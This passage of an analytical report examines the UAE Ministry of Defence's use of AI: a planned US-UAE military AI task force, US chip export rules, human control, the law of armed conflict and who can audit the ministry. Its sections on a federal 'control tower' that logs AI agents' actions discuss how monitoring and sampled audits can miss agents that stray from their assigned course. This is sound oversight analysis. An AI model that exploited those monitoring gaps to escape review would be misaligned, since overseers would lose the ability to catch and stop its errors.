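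The task force may not have started work. In July Captain Tim Hawkins, a CENTCOM spokesman, told DefenseScoop that the two sides first had to finish a memorandum of understanding, which they hoped to sign within weeks. On 22 August, Ata's *UAE, US launch world's first bilateral military AI Task Force* still placed the formal launch "in the coming weeks". That article closely follows CENTCOM's July announcement, even repeating that the June visit took place "last month", so it is poor evidence of the task force's status in late August. As of early December, there appears to be no public report of a signing or a launch. The two militaries could have started without announcing it, but that would be odd after they publicised the plan.

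A former senior US defence official, who spoke to DefenseScoop anonymously, called the announcement "unusually broad" and wondered whether it was mainly a signal. The official wanted to know how secret the work would be, who could approve sharing information, which networks the team would use and how it would protect them from Iranian cyberattacks. The official also asked what American forces would give the UAE in return for its data.

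An invented example shows why these questions are hard. Suppose the team builds software that predicts drone launches from Emirati radar records and American satellite images. If American rules prevent Emiratis from seeing the images, they may also prevent them from seeing the forecasts, since a forecast can reveal what the images show. The Emiratis would then have supplied half the data for a tool that only the Americans could use. The team could leave out the images and share everything, but the forecasts would probably be less accurate.

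CENTCOM argues for the task force on the grounds that both militaries need new AI tools quickly. Hawkins told DefenseScoop that senior leaders in both countries had long wanted closer cooperation of this kind, and that the tools would keep American forces effective as conditions in the region change. Cooper described the UAE as one of the most capable partners in the region. The former official did not really dispute this, and accepted that the task force was a good idea in principle and that CENTCOM would benefit from Emirati data. The two sides disagree about whether the arrangement will work in practice, which depends largely on terms the memorandum would have to settle. If the signing has been slow, those terms are a likely reason.

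### American chips and the worry about China

Large AI systems need advanced chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. The US government can therefore influence who can run such systems in the UAE.

The US Commerce Department relaxed its export controls on the UAE on 10 July 2026. Its rule in the Federal Register moves the country into a more trusted group and lets Emirati government agencies, "including the Ministry of Defense and Armed Forces", receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Those agencies can also use a simpler procedure for some military equipment, satellites and goods with both civilian and military uses. The approval does not cover state-owned companies or the agencies' contractors.

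This affects the ministry's choice of partners, because the exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user have approval.

| Who receives and uses the chips in the UAE | Is an American licence necessary? |
|---|---|
| The ministry or the armed forces | No |
| G42 or Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No |
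| EDGE | Yes, unless it obtains approval |
| A private contractor such as defenseAI | Yes, unless it obtains approval |
| A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China | Yes |

EDGE could still buy a server and deliver it to the ministry, since the rule does not require purchasers or intermediaries to be approved. But if EDGE kept the server in its own building and used it to run software for the ministry, it would probably count as an end user and need a licence. It could also apply for approval, and the Commerce Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The ministry's simplest options are to own the machines or to rent computing from a company that already has approval.

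Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, described the rule as a boost to relations between the two countries and a source of revenue for American technology companies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig was more cautious in *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*, contrasting headlines about broad new access with the practical benefits for some commercial companies. The Commerce Department expected only about 50 fewer licence applications a year, although a single application can cover a very large order.

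American critics worry that the UAE's ties to China could put this technology at risk. Smugglers could ship chips onward, and the Commerce Department acknowledges that illicit networks might exploit the UAE's trade links. A Chinese company could also buy the chips through a new subsidiary in Dubai, or rent time on them over the internet.

American rules now cover both the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and the rental of computing power. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is located, as Mondaq explains. On 19 November it introduced a worldwide control on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total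 processing performance" to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

The control should apply to Core42 and American cloud companies in Abu Dhabi too, because the approvals granted in July do not override restrictions on how customers use the chips. The November rule also extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. The UAE is not on that list, so the US government still appears to consider it a safer destination than those five countries.

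DefenseScoop reported that after the July rule, critics in Congress and elsewhere in the government pointed to China's influence in the UAE. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about possible national security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The dispute also concerns a possible conflict of interest, which tighter security at Emirati data centres would not resolve. The Commerce Department promised to look favourably on chip applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family.

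In June 2026 Saeed Al Hajeri, a Minister of State, led a delegation that included G42, Core42 and MGX to the Pax Silica Summit in Washington, where allied governments and technology companies discussed secure supply chains for AI. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) describes the UAE as a "trusted global partner". The statement came two weeks before the July rule, so it is not a direct reply to the rule's critics.

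The Commerce Department's explanation supports the Emirati position better. It describes the UAE as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and notes that an American export control officer works there. But the department was also defending its own decision. Sceptics would learn more from published inspection results, such as how many chips inspectors counted and how many were missing.

### Sovereign AI on imported chips

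Sovereign AI is AI whose data, computing and software a state can control without depending on a foreign supplier. The ministry cannot fully meet that definition while it relies on imported chips, but it can reduce its dependence by keeping its data in the UAE, running open models on its own machines and hiring Emirati engineers who can repair the software. defenseAI, whose engineers work in the UAE, could help with the software if the ministry gets the source code and its staff learn to maintain it.

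If the United States stopped exports, the chips the ministry already owns would normally keep working, but it would gradually run short of computing power. For example, if it had 1,000 chips, all in use, and each year its needs grew by 30% and 5% of the chips failed, then after two years without exports it would have about 900 working chips and need 1,690. It could do only about half the work it wanted, and officials would have to decide which systems to keep running. Spare chips would delay the shortage, although they lose value quickly as better ones appear.

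The chiplet project would remove only part of this dependence. Lockheed Martin's announcement covers design and assembly, so the UAE would probably still need foreign factories to make the silicon. It would also rely on Lockheed Martin and its American partners for much of the expertise, at least at first.

Under the July rule, G42 and Core42 must either "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their licence-free access to chips. The choice is awkward for Core42 because it sells sovereign cloud services. If it became American, its servers could stay in Abu Dhabi, but American courts could order it to hand over data under its control, as they can with other American providers. If it stayed Emirati, its future chip supply would depend on a decision in Washington.

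The deadline falls about a year before the federal government is due to reach its agentic AI target, when demand for computing will probably be rising quickly. The ministry's own approval has no expiry date, although Washington could change the rule. For its most sensitive work, the ministry would therefore be safer buying its own machines than renting Core42's, even if a partner writes the software.

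## Human control, law and accountability

Human control means that someone can understand, approve and stop an AI system, and is responsible for what it does. That responsibility must rest with a person whichever company supplies the ministry's AI. How much control the ministry needs depends on the task, because ordering the wrong office supplies does far less harm than selecting the wrong target. Gulf News' report of the April announcement mentions neither human control nor the use of force.

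### Office work, advice and the use of force

Office administration includes purchasing, personnel records and stock control. Software that advises commanders ranks threats, summarises intelligence or drafts plans, but an officer makes the decision. The use of force is the most serious case because the software helps to aim a weapon or fires it itself. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, defines autonomous weapon systems as those "capable of selecting and applying force to targets without human intervention".

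| Use | Example | What an error could do | Place in the April announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office administration | An agent orders vehicle filters | Waste money or delay repairs | Plainly covered by "resource management" |
| Advice to commanders | Software ranks routes for moving fuel to a damaged base | Lead a commander into a bad decision | Probably covered by "planning and data analysis" |
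| Use of force | Software selects a target and fires | Kill people | Not mentioned, but not excluded |

The entry for advice is "probably" because the ministry did not specify whose planning the AI would support. The only phrase broad enough to include weapons is the aim of integrating AI "across defence operations". That phrase is weak evidence of a weapons programme, especially since the rest of the press release concerns data and resources. But the ministry did not rule one out, which it could have done by stating that no system in the package will select or attack targets.

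A tool's use can also change while its software stays the same. For example, a program might label radar tracks as drones, birds or aircraft for an analyst to read the next morning. If a war starts, an air defence crew might begin using the same list live. If the crew has ten seconds for each track, labelling one a "drone" comes very close to deciding to fire.

Arab News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) quotes a warning from Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow". He was speaking in October, shortly before the institute was due to open an international forum on military AI. He argued that the spread of AI into early warning, reconnaissance and information gathering makes it hard to tell when people start to lose control. These are all forms of data analysis, one of the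 ministry's stated priorities. A rule about human control should therefore depend on how staff use a tool, not on the category under which the ministry bought it.

### From "autonomous" to "human leads"

Official statements differ on the human role in the federal project. In April the Prime Minister promised agentic AI for "autonomous execution and decision-making" and spoke of models that act "without human intervention", according to Dubai Media Office. The same statement also described AI as an "executive partner to support decisions" and promised that people would come first. Dubai Protocol still referred to autonomous decision-making on 12 May.

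Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* presents the August motto, "human leads, AI enables", as the rule for the strategic workstream. The motto does not necessarily apply to an agent that approves permits. It may be a retreat from the position in April, but few people would have expected software to make national policy alone.

It is also too vague to settle how much control a person has. Suppose an agent places 400 small orders a day for a supply office. An official could lead it in at least three ways:

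- The official approves every order. At three minutes each, this takes 20 hours a day, or the full working time of two or three people.
- The official approves only orders above a set price, watches the rest on a screen and can stop the agent at any time.
- The official sets the budget in January and reads a report in December.

"Human leads" could describe any of these arrangements. A price limit is probably the best choice for ordering filters and toner, because the ministry can return a bad order. It would be a poor choice for a system that recommends targets, because nobody can reverse a strike. A useful policy would list the ministry's decisions and assign one of the arrangements to each.

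### The agent control tower

On 14 October 2026, Omar Al Olama told a conference in Dubai that the federal government has a "control tower" for its AI agents. Sky News Arabia (2026) reported that the UAE was revealing it for the first time. According to Emarat Al Youm, the tower follows the agents the government uses in its services and records their actions and how they reach decisions. AI systems and employees can audit these records continuously. The purpose is to reduce the risk that an agent departs from its assigned course.

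In the earlier example of supplier registration, an agent working from a four-day-old copy of the licence register rejected a valid company. A good log would show which record the agent read, the record's date and the rule the agent applied. An auditor could then find the cause in minutes and look for other companies rejected for the same reason.

But the log alone would not reveal the error, because it would appear to show an agent correctly rejecting a company with an expired licence. An AI auditor that relied on the same register would reach the same result. Someone would have to compare the register with an outside source, such as a complaint from the company, to discover that the agent and the auditor were both wrong.

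The volume of records is another difficulty. Suppose federal AI agents take a million actions a day, one in every thousand is wrong, and employees check a random sample of 500 each day. The agents would make 1,000 mistakes a day, but the employees would have only a 39% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Over seven days, the chance rises to about 97%. Random checks will therefore find a common fault within a week or so, but they could miss a rare and serious one for months. Auditors would do better to check all the most consequential decisions and sample the rest.

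A log of an AI agent's actions helps only after the fact unless the person reading it can suspend the agent. An auditor who sees an agent sending the wrong part to every base needs the authority to stop it the same day, even if the responsible minister wants the project to continue.

It is unclear who runs the tower. A plausible candidate is the federal authority for AI and data that Al Olama heads, which reports directly to the Cabinet, according to Scene Now's *New Federal Authority to Oversee AI & Digital Government in the UAE* (2026). This is an inference from the authority's remit, which includes aligning national priorities for a digital government system powered by agentic AI and so would fit well with monitoring the agents.

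The tower is also not known to cover defence. Al Olama described it as a federal system for government services, which could include the ministry's dealings with suppliers and conscripts. The tower probably would not cover an agent on a classified military network, because a shared log of that agent's actions would reveal secrets. The ministry could build its own closed tower, with the same kind of records but different auditors.

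### Whether the federal target rewards haste

The government will assess ministers partly on speed, so a minister could gain credit for launching an agent before it is ready. The government addresses this risk through the phased rollout, which includes continuous assessment of results.

This answer is sound in principle, but the way the government has organised the work weakens it. In June it began a 90-day sprint in which 50 federal entities were to develop AI agents. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* describes regular monitoring intended to keep up "delivery momentum" and ensure that selected services launched on time. This monitoring makes late launches less likely but does little to delay unsafe ones, and it could discourage a team from reporting a problem late in the sprint.

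Ninety days may still be long enough for some services. If an agent handles about 300 test cases without an error, its developers can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases is below 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%). A service that receives 20 applications a day reaches 300 in 15 working days, but one that receives two a day needs 150 working days, more than twice the number in the sprint. To show that serious errors affect fewer than one case in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 cases, far more than most small services could supply.

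The objection is therefore weak for busy, low-risk services and strong for rare decisions with serious consequences. Defence involves many such decisions. A force seldom moves an air defence battery under attack, so the ministry could not collect thousands of real cases before trusting an agent with that decision. It would have to rely on simulations, which can leave out problems that arise in practice.

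In October, Al Olama spoke of providing half of federal services through AI agents over "the coming two years". Taken literally, this would move the deadline from April to October 2028, but it was probably just loose wording. An agent that officials had delayed or withdrawn after a poor assessment, with no penalty for the minister, would be better evidence that the government values caution.

### The strike on a school in Minab

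The clearest recent warning about over-reliance on AI is a February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, which killed about 120 children. The strike involved an American system and is not evidence about any software the Emirati ministry uses. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the US military's Maven system, which runs on Palantir software, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the opening phase of the war.

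According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the cause remains unsettled.

The press account and Palantir's denial could both be true. Suppose a target database still lists a building as a barracks years after it became a school. The software works as designed and ranks the building as a valuable target, and an officer approves it. The developer could truthfully say that the software did not malfunction, even though the military would probably have avoided the strike if an analyst had looked at a recent photograph. This example is hypothetical and may not match what happened in Minab.

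People may have checked the targets despite the pace of the strikes. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which is too fast for a single officer to review properly. But if each review took ten minutes, seven officers on duty at all times could review them all. Adequate review depended on whether the military provided enough reviewers, gave them current information and let them reject targets. According to the press reports, people raised warnings that others ignored. If so, another human approval would not have helped much unless the person giving it had the power to stop the strike.

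A supplier may also be unable to explain such an event or reconstruct how a customer's staff used its model. Maven was reportedly running Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

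The Emirati ministry has good reason to record what an officer saw as well as what the software did. The record should include the age of each source, any warning on the screen and how long the officer spent on the decision. Al Olama warned in 2021 that people who deploy AI without understanding it will end up harming others, and this applies to AI that gives advice as much as to AI in weapons.

### The law of armed conflict and weapons reviews

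The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whether or not the planners used AI. In 1983 the UAE joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting people in war. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also call off the attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

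These duties fall on people, so a commander cannot pass them to a program or its supplier. In the example of the old barracks, "everything feasible" would probably include checking the date of the photograph, at least if a newer one was available and the attack could wait. AI may raise this standard in some cases, because an officer will find it harder to argue that a search was not feasible if a tool can search every recent image of a building in five seconds.

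Article 36 of the protocol requires a state to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare before adopting it, and to decide whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This requirement clearly covers an autonomous drone but not a database of vehicle parts. Software that recommends targets is a less clear case because it does not fire weapons itself, but it can change how a force fights, so there is a strong argument for treating it as part of a "method of warfare".

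Software updates complicate these reviews, as they do security certification. If a ministry reviews a targeting tool in January and the supplier updates the underlying model in March and June, the review covers only the first version. The ministry could freeze the software, which leaves it with an ageing model, or repeat the important tests after each update. Repeating the tests is usually better, but it requires lawyers and engineers to work together all year.

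The protocol does not require a state to publish its reviews, so outsiders may not know whether the UAE conducts them. The ministry could confirm that it reviews AI used in targeting, and name the office that does so, without endangering any secrets.

### The UAE's position on military AI

The UAE has moved towards supporting international rules on autonomous weapons, judging by its votes at the UN General Assembly. It abstained on the first resolution on the subject in December 2023 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). A year later it voted in favour, according to the roll call for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024).

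| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstained | UAE | Saudi Arabia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | – | 4 | 11 | Abstained | Abstained | – |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | In favour | Abstained | In favour |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Neither against nor abstaining | Abstained | Against |

The 2025 entry is less exact because the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names only the countries that voted against or abstained, and the UAE is not among them. It was therefore either one of the 164 that voted in favour or one of the 16, out of 193 members, that did not take part. A vote in favour is much more likely. The same is true of another resolution that day, on AI in the military domain, which passed by 167 votes to 5 and arranged further discussions in Geneva.

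The UAE changed its position soon after the Cabinet approved a national stance on international AI policy in October 2024. The stance may have prompted the change, although the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE's stance on AI Policy* (2024) presents the stance as a response to AI's challenges in general. Two offices wrote it, including that of Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology. The National (2025) reported that Sharaf urged delegates at a Geneva summit on AI ethics to consider safety and defence issues jointly.

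In October 2026, Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, called for clear controls to stop autonomous systems from deciding to kill people or launch weapons, including missiles and warheads. He wanted countries to commit to dates, and argued that major powers must agree on rules for AI in destructive systems (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*).

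Taken literally, Al Olama's proposal could create a problem for the UAE's own air defences. Suppose 30 drones arrive within five minutes and an officer needs 20 seconds to approve each interception. Approving them all would take ten minutes, so half the drones would get through. The crew could let the system fire automatically at anything that flies like a drone inside a closed area, or the officer could approve the whole group at once. A sensible ban might allow automatic fire against unmanned weapons, where a mistake is less likely to kill someone, but forbid automatic attacks on people. Al Olama is also a civilian minister with no command over the forces, so his remarks are not military policy.

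International law is unlikely to settle the question soon. Talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to continue for two more years, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The aim is to regulate autonomous weapons by 2028, but opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel weakened the text and left open whether any future rules will be binding, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States, the UAE's closest partner in military AI, is one of the main opponents of the rules that Emirati diplomats have supported.

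Two voluntary efforts cover military AI more broadly, including systems that advise commanders. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024. The American-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, also from 2023, asks states to carry out legal reviews, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, train staff not to trust AI too readily and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The official lists of endorsing states would show whether the UAE has joined either effort. An endorsement would not be legally binding, but outsiders could judge the ministry against the commitments it contains.

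### Who can audit the ministry

The UAE's data protection law offers little help to someone wronged by a ministry's AI. Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, as issued, gives people the right to object to certain automated decisions that seriously affect them. But it excludes government data, government bodies that process personal data, and personal data held by security and judicial authorities. The Ministry of Defence falls under at least the first two. If its software wrongly classified a conscript as medically fit, he could not use this law to challenge the result, although he might have a right of appeal under military rules.

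Many countries exempt defence from their privacy laws for good reasons, since an enemy could learn a lot if anyone could request military records. But the exemption also removes one of the ordinary ways people discover errors, so other checks have to catch more of them.

The constitution provides two checks on the ministry. Article 136 establishes an independent auditor, now the UAE Accountability Authority, for the accounts of the federation and its bodies. This appears to include the ministry, although secrecy rules may restrict what the auditors see or publish. The Federal National Council, a largely advisory assembly that is half elected and half appointed, can put questions to ministers. However, Article 92 lets the Cabinet block a debate by informing the council that it would be contrary to the country's highest interests, and the Cabinet could readily apply this to a debate on military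 AI during a conflict.

A financial audit would also miss most of the ways AI can fail. Auditors could confirm that the ministry paid the agreed price for a planning tool without discovering that, say, a third of its plans were unusable. To find that out, they would need the tool's logs, a set of test cases and someone able to rerun them.

The assistant minister's office supervises the ministry's projects but also has an interest in their success, which makes it a poor final judge of whether they work. Task Force Talon Synapse would complicate oversight further, because an Emirati auditor might have no right to inspect the American part of a shared system.

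The federal AI authority would be more independent, provided that its mandate extends to defence and its staff have security clearance. Its staff could inspect classified systems in private and publish only the number inspected, the number suspended and the kinds of fault found. The US Government Accountability Office has worked in a similar way with the American armed forces for decades. Its published audit of predictive maintenance named the services that had failed to measure their results, without disclosing details that would help an enemy disable an engine.
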